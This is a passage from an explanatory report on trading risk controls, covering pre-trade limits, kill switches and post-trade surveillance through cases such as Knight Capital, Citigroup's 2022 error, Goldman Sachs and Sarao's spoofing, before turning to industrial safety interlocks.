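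| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | none | $444bn |
| Hard limits on single orders | $248bn | $196bn |
| Soft limits, which the trader overrode | none | $196bn |
| Missing data and closed markets | $7bn | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during selling | $163bn | about $25bn |
| Cancellation by the trader | everything left | $1.4bn already sold |

The hard limits at Citigroup's London desk blocked any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped more than half of the mistaken basket by value, but they were far too loose. The trader's intended orders would have averaged about $166,000, so the $2 billion limit was roughly 12,000 times that average. Because the limit applied to each order separately, it would in principle have allowed 349 orders worth $698 billion in total, more than the whole mistaken basket. The London desk had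 no hard limit on the basket's total value, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013.

London did have a soft limit of $100 million on the total, along with soft limits on single orders. The basket exceeded them, and a window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large UK banks, 65 of the warnings reported hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could dismiss all the soft warnings with one click, without reading them, and did so.

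Missing data made the mistake harder to see. Because a data feed was unavailable, the system used a price of −1, and the field where the trader checked the basket's value read −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. The warning about the total could not show a figure. A final confirmation window showed the correct remaining value, about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

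From then on, the trade's slow pace limited the harm, as the selling program spread its orders over the rest of the day and sold about $100 million a minute. Another control suspended trading in any stock whose price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. The FCA concluded that the original 5% threshold would have suspended more orders.

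People were also meant to monitor the trades, but the team that normally did so was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. While European share prices fell, the covering team was calling other trading desks and checking the news to find out why. A third group's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07, eleven minutes after sending the basket, and cancelled the rest at 09:10. The episode cost Citigroup $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

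Within eleven days, Citigroup had added a hard limit of $4 billion on the whole basket, cut the limit on single orders to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. The new basket limit would have stopped the May error completely. But it is nearly 70 times the sale that the trader intended, so a mistake that made the basket 50 times too large could still get past it, and the soft warnings would have to catch it.

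An earlier mistake at the same firm shows that blocking an order can do harm. In May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part. They did not notice the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. The purchase alone pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit worked as designed, but it applied to each order separately, and the trade was safe only if the purchase and sale went through together.

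The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed a trade through all of them. An end-to-end test might have revealed the missing limit. The PRA had been warning the firm about its trading controls since 2018.

### What brokers still get wrong

The UK rules that Citigroup broke come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. Its technical standard for automated trading, RTS 6, specifies the kinds of limit a firm needs in more detail than the SEC's rule does. These include price collars, maximum order sizes and a cap on the number of messages a program may send. Firms must also have a throttle that switches off a strategy after a set number of repeated trades and keeps it off until a member of staff turns it back on. Like the SEC, the EU lets each firm choose the numbers.

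Choosing limits is still a problem fifteen years after the SEC adopted its market access rule. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, reports its latest findings in *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Some firms had set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business, as Merrill did, or could not show why they had chosen them. Others raised a customer's limit during the day without requiring approval, or had no procedure for lowering it again. Citigroup had similarly left its price control at its emergency level for two years.

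Some brokers exempted certain types of order from their price checks, including aggressively priced orders, which are the most likely to need checking. Others ran several control systems and did not look at a customer's activity across all of them. FINRA also criticised firms that let an exchange set thresholds for them, which breaks the requirement for exclusive control. Some could not document their annual review and had no list of the systems and thresholds they had examined. FINRA does not report how common these failings are.

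FINRA's recommendations for soft limits would have changed what happened at Citigroup. FINRA recommends that staff who release an order after a warning follow written steps and record their reasons, and that a supervisor then review whether those reasons were good enough. It also advises firms to have a substitute, such as the previous day's closing price, ready for when market data is missing. For hard limits, it recommends testing whether the limit would stop a plausible mistake, such as a very large order in a thinly traded stock.

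## Can a kill switch stop a fast system in time?

A kill switch is meant to contain the damage when a fault gets past the limits set in advance, which usually have gaps. On 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital traded out of control for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Knight had position limits, a monitoring screen and experienced staff on duty, but nobody disconnected the program in time.

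### Old code on the eighth server

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS program split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. One SMARS function, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if Power Peg was activated, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

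In July 2012, Knight was preparing SMARS to handle a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, so that the flag would activate only the new function. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

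The program for small investors began on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were filled, but it did not pass this to SMARS. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and short positions of $3.15 billion in 74 others. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the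 price moved by more than 10%.

### A $2 million limit that blocked nothing

The surplus trades went into Knight's internal 33 Account, which held trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had never linked that limit to the software that sent orders. As a result, the unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

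Knight relied instead on people watching a screen called PMON, which showed positions only after the trades. PMON did not display the limits, so a viewer had to remember that the 33 Account was supposed to stay below $2 million. It also gave no automatic alerts, so the limit did not work even as a soft limit. When trading was heavy, PMON fell behind and its figures became inaccurate, as happened that morning.

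Even so, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes was spent working out what was wrong. The account mixed positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Power Peg was still on those servers and began processing orders there too.

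The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group if losses passed a limit, but nothing similar for SMARS.

Knight's loss was large partly because the firm took 45 minutes to stop SMARS. Its unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, compared with the roughly $100 million a minute that Citigroup's program sold by mistake in 2022, but Citigroup's trader cancelled that sale after 14 minutes. If Knight's losses built up evenly, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have reduced them from $460 million to about $51 million.

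A person with a kill switch could have prevented most of the damage, but a hard limit enforced by a machine could have prevented nearly all of it. At Knight's average pace, the 33 Account would have reached a $2 million limit in about a second, too soon for a person to step in. If the loss had stayed in proportion to the position, it would have been about $140,000.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders. After the 2012 failure, it paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

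### Who can stop what

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on interviews with more than 30 market participants, including brokers, trading firms and exchanges. Every exchange interviewed and two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had experienced at least one runaway algorithm. One firm had two, the second because someone introduced a bug while fixing the first. The paper lists a kill switch among the controls that might have contained Knight Capital's loss.

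A kill switch usually blocks new orders and cancels those still waiting at an exchange. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from the futures industry trade association FIA, encourages trading firms to build their own. According to the guidance, brokers may want one too, and an exchange may provide one for both to use.

| Level | What the switch can stop | Who can trigger it |
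|---|---|---|
| Strategy | One trading system | The trader or the person responsible for risk |
| Firm | All of the firm's trading | Staff to whom the firm has given this authority |
| Broker | One customer, or one of the customer's systems | The broker |
| Exchange | One participant's orders on that exchange | The exchange, or staff whom firms and brokers have registered to use its switch |

A narrow kill switch interrupts less of the healthy trading, but staff need to know more about the fault before they can use it. Switching off the eighth server would have interrupted very little at Knight, but nobody knew it was the faulty one. To disconnect all of SMARS, staff needed to know only that the excess orders came from SMARS, but doing so would have interrupted roughly a tenth of Knight's trading. Someone who knew only that the firm's positions looked wrong would have had to stop all of the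 firm's trading.

Brokers and exchanges have their own switches in case a firm cannot or will not stop itself. FIA advises that a trader should not be able to override a broker's stop. A firm whose network fails completely may be unable to cancel its orders, so exchanges offer a service that tries to cancel them automatically when the connection drops. But each exchange sees only the orders it receives. The Chicago Fed's researchers found that when a firm used several brokers and exchanges, sometimes nobody knew all of its positions. One exchange could detect a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that built up a position slowly.

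The EU standard RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires a firm-wide kill switch. Under its section *Means to ensure resilience*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue where it trades. The chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems* also requires a policy on when to use this function and another way to manage the orders and positions that remain.

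### Should a person or a machine pull the switch?

An automatic trigger stops the system when a measurement, such as the day's loss or the number of messages per second, crosses a threshold. It can act in a fraction of a second, but it reacts only to what it measures. A person takes minutes but can respond to something nobody thought to measure, such as a phone call from puzzled staff at an exchange.

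FIA regards the kill switch as a last resort, to be used only after a "qualitative decision" that other measures have failed or are not feasible. It says the switch may be redundant where traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate pre-trade controls. This is true by definition if "adequate" means that no faulty order can get through. But Knight believed that its controls at several points in an order's path satisfied the SEC's rule, even though it lacked one at the router, the last point before the market.

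The UK's bank regulator, the PRA (2018), expects firms to have both manual and automatic kill switches, and to require a person to restart trading after either is used. A firm should name the switch's owner, decide beforehand what will happen to outstanding orders, and periodically test the switch, including how quickly it works. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about another $31 million during a three-minute shutdown procedure.

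The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. On 1 August, 212 customer orders went into the faulty code, known as Power Peg, and millions of orders came out. A trigger based on that ratio would have worked even if no one knew about the code.

### What a stop costs

A kill switch prevents further trades but does not reverse earlier ones. When SMARS stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares and short positions, so its final loss depended on the prices at which it could close these positions.

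Stopping can also create new risks. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of shares and its program is about to sell futures contracts to protect against a market fall. If someone triggers the kill switch between those two steps, the firm owns the shares without protection, and a 2% fall costs it $200,000. FIA therefore says that a kill switch may still let through orders that reduce risk. This helps only if the software can identify those orders, and Knight's position records were unreliable. FIA also wants automatic cancellation after a lost connection to be optional, because cancelling orders would increase some firms' risk.

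The PRA tells banks to plan for faults that stop trading as well as faults that keep it going when it should stop, since a bank that stops trading may fail to meet its obligations. Knight's customers included other brokers, which relied on it to handle their own customers' orders. If Knight had stopped all trading, those brokers would have had to look for another route to the market in the first minutes of the trading day.

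Whether to stop immediately or investigate first depends on how these costs compare with the cost of waiting. Let p be the probability that the system really is faulty, L the extra loss from investigating first if it is, and C the cost of stopping a healthy system. Stopping immediately is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $1 million. Letting a faulty system run during a five-minute investigation would cost $51 million at Knight's average rate of loss, so staff should stop the system if they think there is even a 2% chance of a fault.

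This rule is hard for people to follow. If they stop the system whenever the chance of a fault is 2%, they will stop a healthy system 49 times for every real fault, and each time they will have to explain a $1 million mistake to their manager. If they wait, they will usually turn out to have been right. Staff may well hesitate, especially if they have no written rule to point to. The PRA expects a firm's procedure to set out in advance the considerations that bear on stopping and restarting, and a rule of that kind can also protect the person who follows it.

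Automatic triggers avoid the delay caused by human hesitation, but they produce false alarms. Suppose a trigger checks a trading program once a minute and misfires once in every 10,000 checks. The US stock market is open for 390 minutes a day, so the trigger will cause about ten false stops a year. If there is also one real fault a year, about ten in every eleven stops will be false. The staff who restart the program will learn that stops are usually mistakes.

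### How Goldman Sachs lifted its own stops

Just over a year after Knight's failure, automatic stops at Goldman Sachs did take effect, but an employee turned them off. Goldman's software tried to match customers' options orders with the bank's own provisional offers to trade, which were supposed to stay inside the bank until the software found a match. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015), Goldman switched to a new system on 19 August 2013 without configuring it properly or telling Mission Control, the unit that monitored the options trading group.

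The next morning, the error turned the provisional offers into real orders, all priced at $1. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour. The bank's price check allowed much wider deviations before the market opened than during normal hours. The SEC concluded that the normal setting would have stopped thousands of the orders.

Goldman also had automatic blocks that shut off outgoing options messages when their rate passed a threshold, but an employee in Mission Control lifted several of them. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* reports that staff did this repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. The employee believed he had the authority to do this, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The SEC found that Goldman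 had not properly circulated its policies on the blocks, and that the employees responsible for the blocks did not fully understand those policies.

Goldman stopped creating the orders before the market opened and began cancelling those it had already sent, but it was too late to cancel them all. About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the opening. The exchanges then cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on obvious errors, which reduced the loss from a potential $500 million to about $38 million. Most of the potential loss was therefore avoided by correcting trades afterwards, which is possible only where somebody has the power to do so. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

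Requiring a person to restart a system, as the PRA now does, would not have been enough here, because a person did restart it. The restart also needs conditions, such as an explanation for the stop or the agreement of a second person. A block that returns soon after someone lifts it should count as strong evidence of a fault. With the false alarm rates above, the chance that the first stop reflects a real fault is one in eleven. If false alarms were independent, a second stop a minute later would raise that chance above 99%, because two false alarms so close together would be very unlikely. In practice, one busy morning might set off several false alarms, so a second stop would be weaker evidence, but it would still justify finding out why the block had returned.

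### Stopping everyone at once

A market-wide circuit breaker pauses trading for all participants when prices move too far. In the US stock market, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index pauses trading in all shares for 15 minutes, unless the fall happens near the end of the day. No firm loses business to a rival by stopping, because the rival has to stop too. FIA recommends that exchanges publish the thresholds so that traders can anticipate a halt, and interrupt trading sparingly because large price movements are often a legitimate response to news.

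A trading halt triggered by a broad index protects the market from a sudden collapse, but it may not stop a single firm's faulty program. Knight's program bought some stocks and sold others, so its effects on the index would have partly cancelled out. Knight could have gone bankrupt without the index moving far enough to halt trading.

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, whether authorities need guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research, not a plan. She noted that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many AI agents reacted in the same way to the same event, they could make a market fall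 worse. The Bank is experimenting with simulated AI traders, together with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which design features could lead to herding.

Breeden also thought it unlikely that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. Her speech did not discuss the limits of a market-wide stop, but a group of outside experts that she co-chairs had discussed them in February. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that meeting, members thought that AI agents could shorten decision times enough to challenge kill switches and circuit breakers. Some worried that using a kill switch to shut down a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. These were members' opinions and not the Bank's policy. Some members also asked whether AI trading posed any new risk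 compared with older trading programs.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for the June meeting describe a four-step approach to responding when an AI system fails: identify the type of failure, detect its signs, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen beforehand. A firm that worked through these steps in order during an emergency would risk repeating Knight's mistake of diagnosing the fault while the system kept trading. The approach makes more sense as preparation, where the firm decides in advance the minimum evidence needed to trigger containment.

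Members also distinguished between fast and slow contagion. After an outage at a shared AI provider, trouble could spread between firms within minutes. Similar errors could also build up gradually at many firms and become apparent only when someone compared their records. In the slow case, individual firms might not see anything unusual enough to make them press a kill switch, and prices might never move fast enough to trigger a circuit breaker.

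## What does review after the fact catch, and how late?

Some harmful trading never breaks a limit or moves prices enough for anyone to press a kill switch. The main way to find it is post-trade surveillance, the search of completed orders and trades for errors, manipulation and rule-breaking. This kind of review is used to undo harm, deter it, establish who was responsible and correct limits that failed. How soon it must happen depends on the use. An exchange has to cancel a mistaken trade before other people make further trades that rely on it, and a firm has to correct a limit before the fault recurs, but prosecutors can charge a manipulator years later.

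### From a trade to an investigation

Suppose a fund buys 10,000 shares through a broker, which sends an order for 4,000 to one exchange and an order for 6,000 to another. As each part trades, the broker's surveillance staff receive an execution report with the price, quantity and time. They can see at once if the fund has bought ten times its usual amount. But they don't know what the fund is doing through other brokers, and each exchange sees only the orders it received. Someone has to combine these records to see all of the fund's orders and trades.

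Software then searches the records for suspicious patterns. One is spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders he intends to cancel. A simple rule might raise an alert when somebody enters unusually large sell orders, buys while they are open, and then cancels nearly all of them. Honest traders also cancel orders when prices move, so an alert is only a reason to look further. An investigator replays the sequence of orders, compares it with the trader's other activity and asks him for an explanation. If the explanation is unconvincing, the case can go to enforcement lawyers, who can obtain emails and other evidence of what the trader intended.

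### The Consolidated Audit Trail

For decades, US regulators collected trading records by sending brokers questionnaires, first on blue paper and then electronically from the late 1980s. Some markets later built their own audit trails, but combining them was slow and prone to error. The SEC proposed a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, in May 2010 and adopted the rule for it in 2012. The exchanges reported that the database was complete in July 2024.

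The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains how the audit trail works. Brokers and exchanges report every step of an order for shares or options: its origin, each time someone passes it on, and any change, cancellation or trade. Each firm gives the order its own identifier. Over several days, the database links these identifiers in a "daisy chain" and assigns the whole chain one number, so an investigator can follow the fund's order from the broker to both exchanges.

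| Deadline after the trading day | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges report their data |
| Day 1, noon | The operator tells them about errors |
| Day 2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can use the raw data |
| Day 3, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges submit corrections |
| Day 6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can use the corrected and linked data |

The database took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times what its designers had planned for in a year. In 2016, the SEC expected it to cost about $56 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the SEC then relaxed several requirements to save money, including the deadlines for linking orders. The 2026 budget is about $156 million. The SEC has also let the operators remove names and other personal details to protect investors' privacy, so regulators still rely on electronic blue sheets and other sources.

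Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database from the exchanges and fund it with money from Congress. Brokers would still report substantially the same information. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

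The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. Two clocks that meet this requirement can differ by up to 100 milliseconds, and a program that sends 1,000 orders a second can send 100 orders in that time. When two firms' programs react to each other, investigators may be unable to tell from the timestamps which acted first.

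### Undoing a trade

Linked data that arrives after six days is too late for cancelling trades. Suppose someone bought 1,000 Anadarko shares at $80 during the crash that Merrill Lynch's order caused in 2013, and resold them a minute later at $90. If the exchange cancels the purchase, the buyer has sold 1,000 shares that he doesn't own. If he has to replace them at $95, he loses $5,000 because of someone else's mistake. The longer the exchange waits, the more resales like this depend on the trade it wants to cancel.

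Exchanges can decide quickly because a price far from the market is usually enough to identify an error. In the Anadarko case, they cancelled trades at or below $87.56, about 3% under the price before the fall. A seller who received $87.60 could not get the trade cancelled this way. The same approach worked for Goldman Sachs, whose program had offered options at $1 regardless of their value. It works less well when a program trades at ordinary prices but in unintended quantities, as Knight Capital's often did. The other parties to those trades had made reasonable deals and had no reason to give them up.

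Cancellation also reverses only the trade itself. It doesn't compensate an investor who saw the price collapse and sold a different stock in alarm.

### How much does a sample find?

When people review records themselves, they can usually read only some of them. Suppose they check a random fraction *f* of actions and always recognise a violation when they see one. They miss any given violation with probability 1 − f, and miss all of *k* violations with probability (1 − f)^k. So:

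probability of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share reviewed | 1 violation | 10 violations | 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is an efficient way to find a fault that repeats. For a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs 100 times, reviewers need to read only about 3% of the records. If it occurs once, they need to read 95%. It therefore makes sense to review every action that could do serious harm by itself and to sample the rest. The purchasing manager could read every order above $1,500 and one in twenty of the others.

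The formula gives the chance of finding a fault but not the time it takes. If a program makes the same mistake 1,000 times a second, even a tiny sample will almost certainly include it. But if nobody draws the sample until the market closes, the program may have made 23 million mistakes by then.

Reviewers also miss some violations in the records they review. If they recognise a violation with probability *r*, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − (1 − fr)^k. With 1% of records reviewed and 100 violations, reviewers who recognise one violation in five have an 18% chance of catching at least one, instead of 63%. For spoofing, *r* is close to zero if they read orders one at a time, because a cancelled order looks normal until someone compares it with the orders around it. Surveillance software can search every record, which brings *f* close to 1. It still has to detect the pattern,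 and someone has to act on the alert.

### Sarao and the cancelled orders

Navinder Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 share index, admitted the findings about his method in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). His main program placed four to six very large sell orders at successive prices, starting at least three or four price steps above the best offer. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling, and the price tended to slip. When the price moved, the program shifted all the orders within about half a second, which kept them visible but unlikely to be filled. Meanwhile, Sarao traded with genuine orders, and then he cancelled the false ones.

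He switched the program on 3,653 times between 2010 and 2015 and placed 19,888 orders with it. Only 90 of those orders traded even in part. The program earned him at least $9.67 million, or about $2,650 per use. The pattern was unmistakable over thousands of uses, though a single one would hardly have justified an investigation.

Limits set in advance are badly suited to catching spoofing. Sarao normally ended the day with no position, and his orders were illegal only because he intended to cancel them. A pre-trade control checks an order before anyone can know whether the trader will cancel it.

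*Criminal Complaint* (LaBerta, 2015), an FBI agent's sworn statement, reports that US and European exchanges noticed several times in 2009 and 2010 that Sarao was placing large orders and quickly cancelling them. When they asked about it, he claimed that he cancelled the orders by hand. CME, the Chicago exchange where he did most of his trading, contacted him in March 2009 about orders he had entered before the market opened. In May 2010, it wrote to tell him that it expected such orders to be in good faith. Later that month, he wrote to his broker that he had called CME and told it to "kiss my ass".

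CME's letter was dated 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. According to the CFTC (2015), Sarao's program had been running for more than two hours just before the fall, with close to $200 million of sell orders pushing down on the price. The agency alleged that this contributed to the conditions for the crash, and Sarao later admitted it. His orders cannot fully explain the crash, because he used the program on more than 400 trading days, most of which had no crash.

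The US Department of Justice filed a criminal complaint against Sarao in February 2015, and the CFTC filed a civil one in April. British police arrested him on 21 April, almost five years after the crash. The CFTC alleged that he had still been manipulating the market two weeks earlier. He was therefore detected much sooner than he was stopped. The charges may not have resulted from an automated alert. Hagens Berman, a law firm that represented a whistleblower, says its client's information prompted both cases. The firm has an interest in saying so, but a tip would help to explain why the authorities acted years after the exchanges first asked questions.

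Review was much better at establishing responsibility. From September 2012, Sarao's new broker recorded which program sent each order. LaBerta found that over 99% of the layered orders came from an automated program that Sarao rarely used for anything else, which undermined his claim to have cancelled orders by hand. His old emails revealed his intentions. In 2009, he had asked a programmer to let him vary the size of his orders, because otherwise "people will become aware of what I am doing".

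Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he was sentenced to a year's home detention, nearly ten years after the crash. He had already spent four months in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked the judge for leniency because he had helped them identify other manipulators.

### JPMorgan and the missing orders

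JPMorgan's surveillance failed at an earlier stage, because many of the orders it should have checked never reached its software. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024) found gaps of varying size in the bank's surveillance of at least 30 trading venues worldwide. On one US futures exchange, the bank left billions of order messages unchecked from 2014 to 2021, more than 99% of the total. Most of the unchecked messages came from three large algorithmic trading firms that used the bank's access to the exchange.

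The cause was that JPMorgan had not configured some data feeds properly. Its quarterly test for missing data left out feeds that came directly from exchanges, because the bank assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no checking. The test was necessary even if the exchange's data was perfect, because the fault was in how the bank received it.

According to the sampling formula, if staff had picked one order at random from the exchange's own records and looked for it in the surveillance system, they would have had a 99% chance of finding it missing. Checking two orders would have raised the chance of discovering the gap to 99.99%. JPMorgan instead discovered the gap by accident in June 2021, while connecting its systems to a new exchange.

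Better alerts would have made no difference to the missing orders, since *f* was zero for them. The bank's software could not have caught a violation in those orders, however often a customer repeated it. The exchange's own surveillance might have caught it, but the bank had a separate duty to supervise the business it handled.

Regulators did not find the gap either, although they had recently examined the bank's surveillance. In September 2020, JPMorgan settled charges of spoofing between 2008 and 2016. As part of the settlement, it told the CFTC that it now monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges and used three main types of alert to look for spoofing. JPMorgan says it did not yet know about the missing data. A description of the alerts could not have revealed the problem to the CFTC, because finding it required comparing what the exchanges sent with what the software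 received.

The penalties came in 2024, about ten years after the earliest gaps. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024), a federal bank regulator, imposed the largest, fining JPMorgan $250 million and requiring it to seek the agency's agreement before connecting to new trading venues. The Federal Reserve fined the bank $98.2 million. The CFTC set a penalty of $200 million but counted $100 million of the bank's payments to the other two regulators toward it, so JPMorgan owed about $448 million in all.

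Because the records still existed, the bank could review them later. Banking Dive quotes a February 2024 filing in which JPMorgan said the review was nearly complete and had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market. This is the bank's own account of its failure. If it is right, the gap was a serious weakness that happened to do little damage. If the review had found manipulation from 2015, the bank could have reported it, but only after the customer had had years to continue. The OCC lifted its order in March 2026.

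### Does the prospect of review deter anyone?

Fortune (2016) reported that the CFTC was seeking more than $38 million from Sarao, whose main program had earned at least $9.67 million. A penalty of that size would have deterred a trader who cared only about money if he thought his chance of being caught was above roughly 25%, because the penalty multiplied by that chance would then exceed the gain. Profits from Sarao's other spoofing methods would raise that threshold, and the risk of prison would lower it. Sarao had some reason to think his chance of being caught was smaller, since exchanges had questioned him repeatedly and he was still trading.

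His cooperation probably raised the chance of catching others. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, he showed officials how to recognise manipulation in the order records, and the government used what it learned to reprogram its detection software. Prosecutors then charged more than a dozen people with spoofing. This is an example of the slow cycle of supervisory control, in which people use experience from one case to improve the search for the next.

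The number of charges is weak evidence of deterrence. It can rise because detection has improved or because more people are breaking the rule, and it leaves out traders who considered spoofing and decided against it. Estimating a detection rate requires knowing how many violations there were, including the ones nobody caught.

A firm can avoid this problem for its own system by planting violations. If it adds 50 artificial spoofing episodes to a test copy of its records and the software flags 30, the detection rate for episodes of that kind is about 60%. Such a test provides little information about methods the testers didn't think of. It also doesn't test whether people act on what they find, which is the step that failed with Sarao.

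Penalties work differently on faults that nobody intends. JPMorgan could not weigh the cost of a surveillance gap it didn't know it had. The threat of a fine could have influenced only the earlier decision about whether to spend money looking for gaps.

### Which harms can wait for a review?

The faster harm accumulates, the more of it a delayed review allows. Sarao's main program earned him at most about $24,000 for each day he used it. If the authorities had stopped him after ten such days, the program would have made about $240,000 instead of $9.67 million. His profit is only a rough measure of the harm to other traders, but a review that took two weeks would clearly have been fast enough to prevent most of that harm. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, more than Sarao's program made in five years, so a review the next morning could only have explained the loss.

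Review can contain a harm like Sarao's because the harm builds up through repetition, leaves a record and consists mostly of money that someone can pay back. But correcting a limit prevents nothing if the fault will never recur, and reviewers cannot sample a violation that nobody recorded. If a loss bankrupts the firm, its managers may learn which limit was wrong only after the business is gone.

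Even then, reviewing an earlier, smaller fault might have helped. After its test-data error in 2011, for example, Knight could have checked all its trading systems and linked its account limits to the software that sent orders.

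## How do industrial plants stay within safe limits without waiting for an operator?

Plants that handle fuel, toxic chemicals or nuclear material depend heavily on limits that take effect before any harm occurs. An explosion can't be reversed afterwards, whereas exchanges were able to cancel many of the trades that followed the mistakes at Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs. Engineers define a *safe operating envelope*, the range of measured conditions in which they know the process is safe. If a measurement gets too close to the edge of that range, a *safety interlock*, a device separate from the normal controls, forces the plant into a safe state without waiting for an operator.

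### Four levels in one fuel tank

The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), UK guidance for depots that store petrol, uses the example of a tank that overflows when the fuel reaches 20 metres. Fuel can flow in at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, which raises the level by 4 centimetres a minute.

The engineers set the limits by working down from the top. An automatic shutdown, or *trip*, takes two minutes to stop the flow, including time for staff to close a second valve from the control room if the first one fails. The level can rise 8 centimetres in that time, so the trip has to act at 19.92 metres. An alarm below the trip alerts the operator, who gets five minutes to stop the flow. If the normal controls also get five minutes, as they do for another tank in the guidance, filling should ordinarily stop at 19.52 metres.

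| Level | Height | What should happen there |
|---|---|---|
| Normal fill level | 19.52 m | The normal controls stop the flow |
| Alarm | 19.72 m | An operator stops the flow |
| Trip | 19.92 m | The interlock stops the flow |
| Design limit | 20.00 m | The tank overflows |

Each height comes from the same relation:

set point = next level up − (rate of rise × time needed to stop the flow)

These are minimum distances. A real tank may need more room because fuel surges while it flows in and expands when it warms up.

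The slower the response, the more of a tank has to be left empty. The guidance describes a third tank, of similar size, that has no automatic trip. The owner timed staff in emergency exercises and allowed ten minutes for each step, so filling has to stop 1.2 metres below the overflow point, which leaves about 540 cubic metres unused. The margin on the first tank is 0.48 metres, or 240 cubic metres.

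### Process safety time

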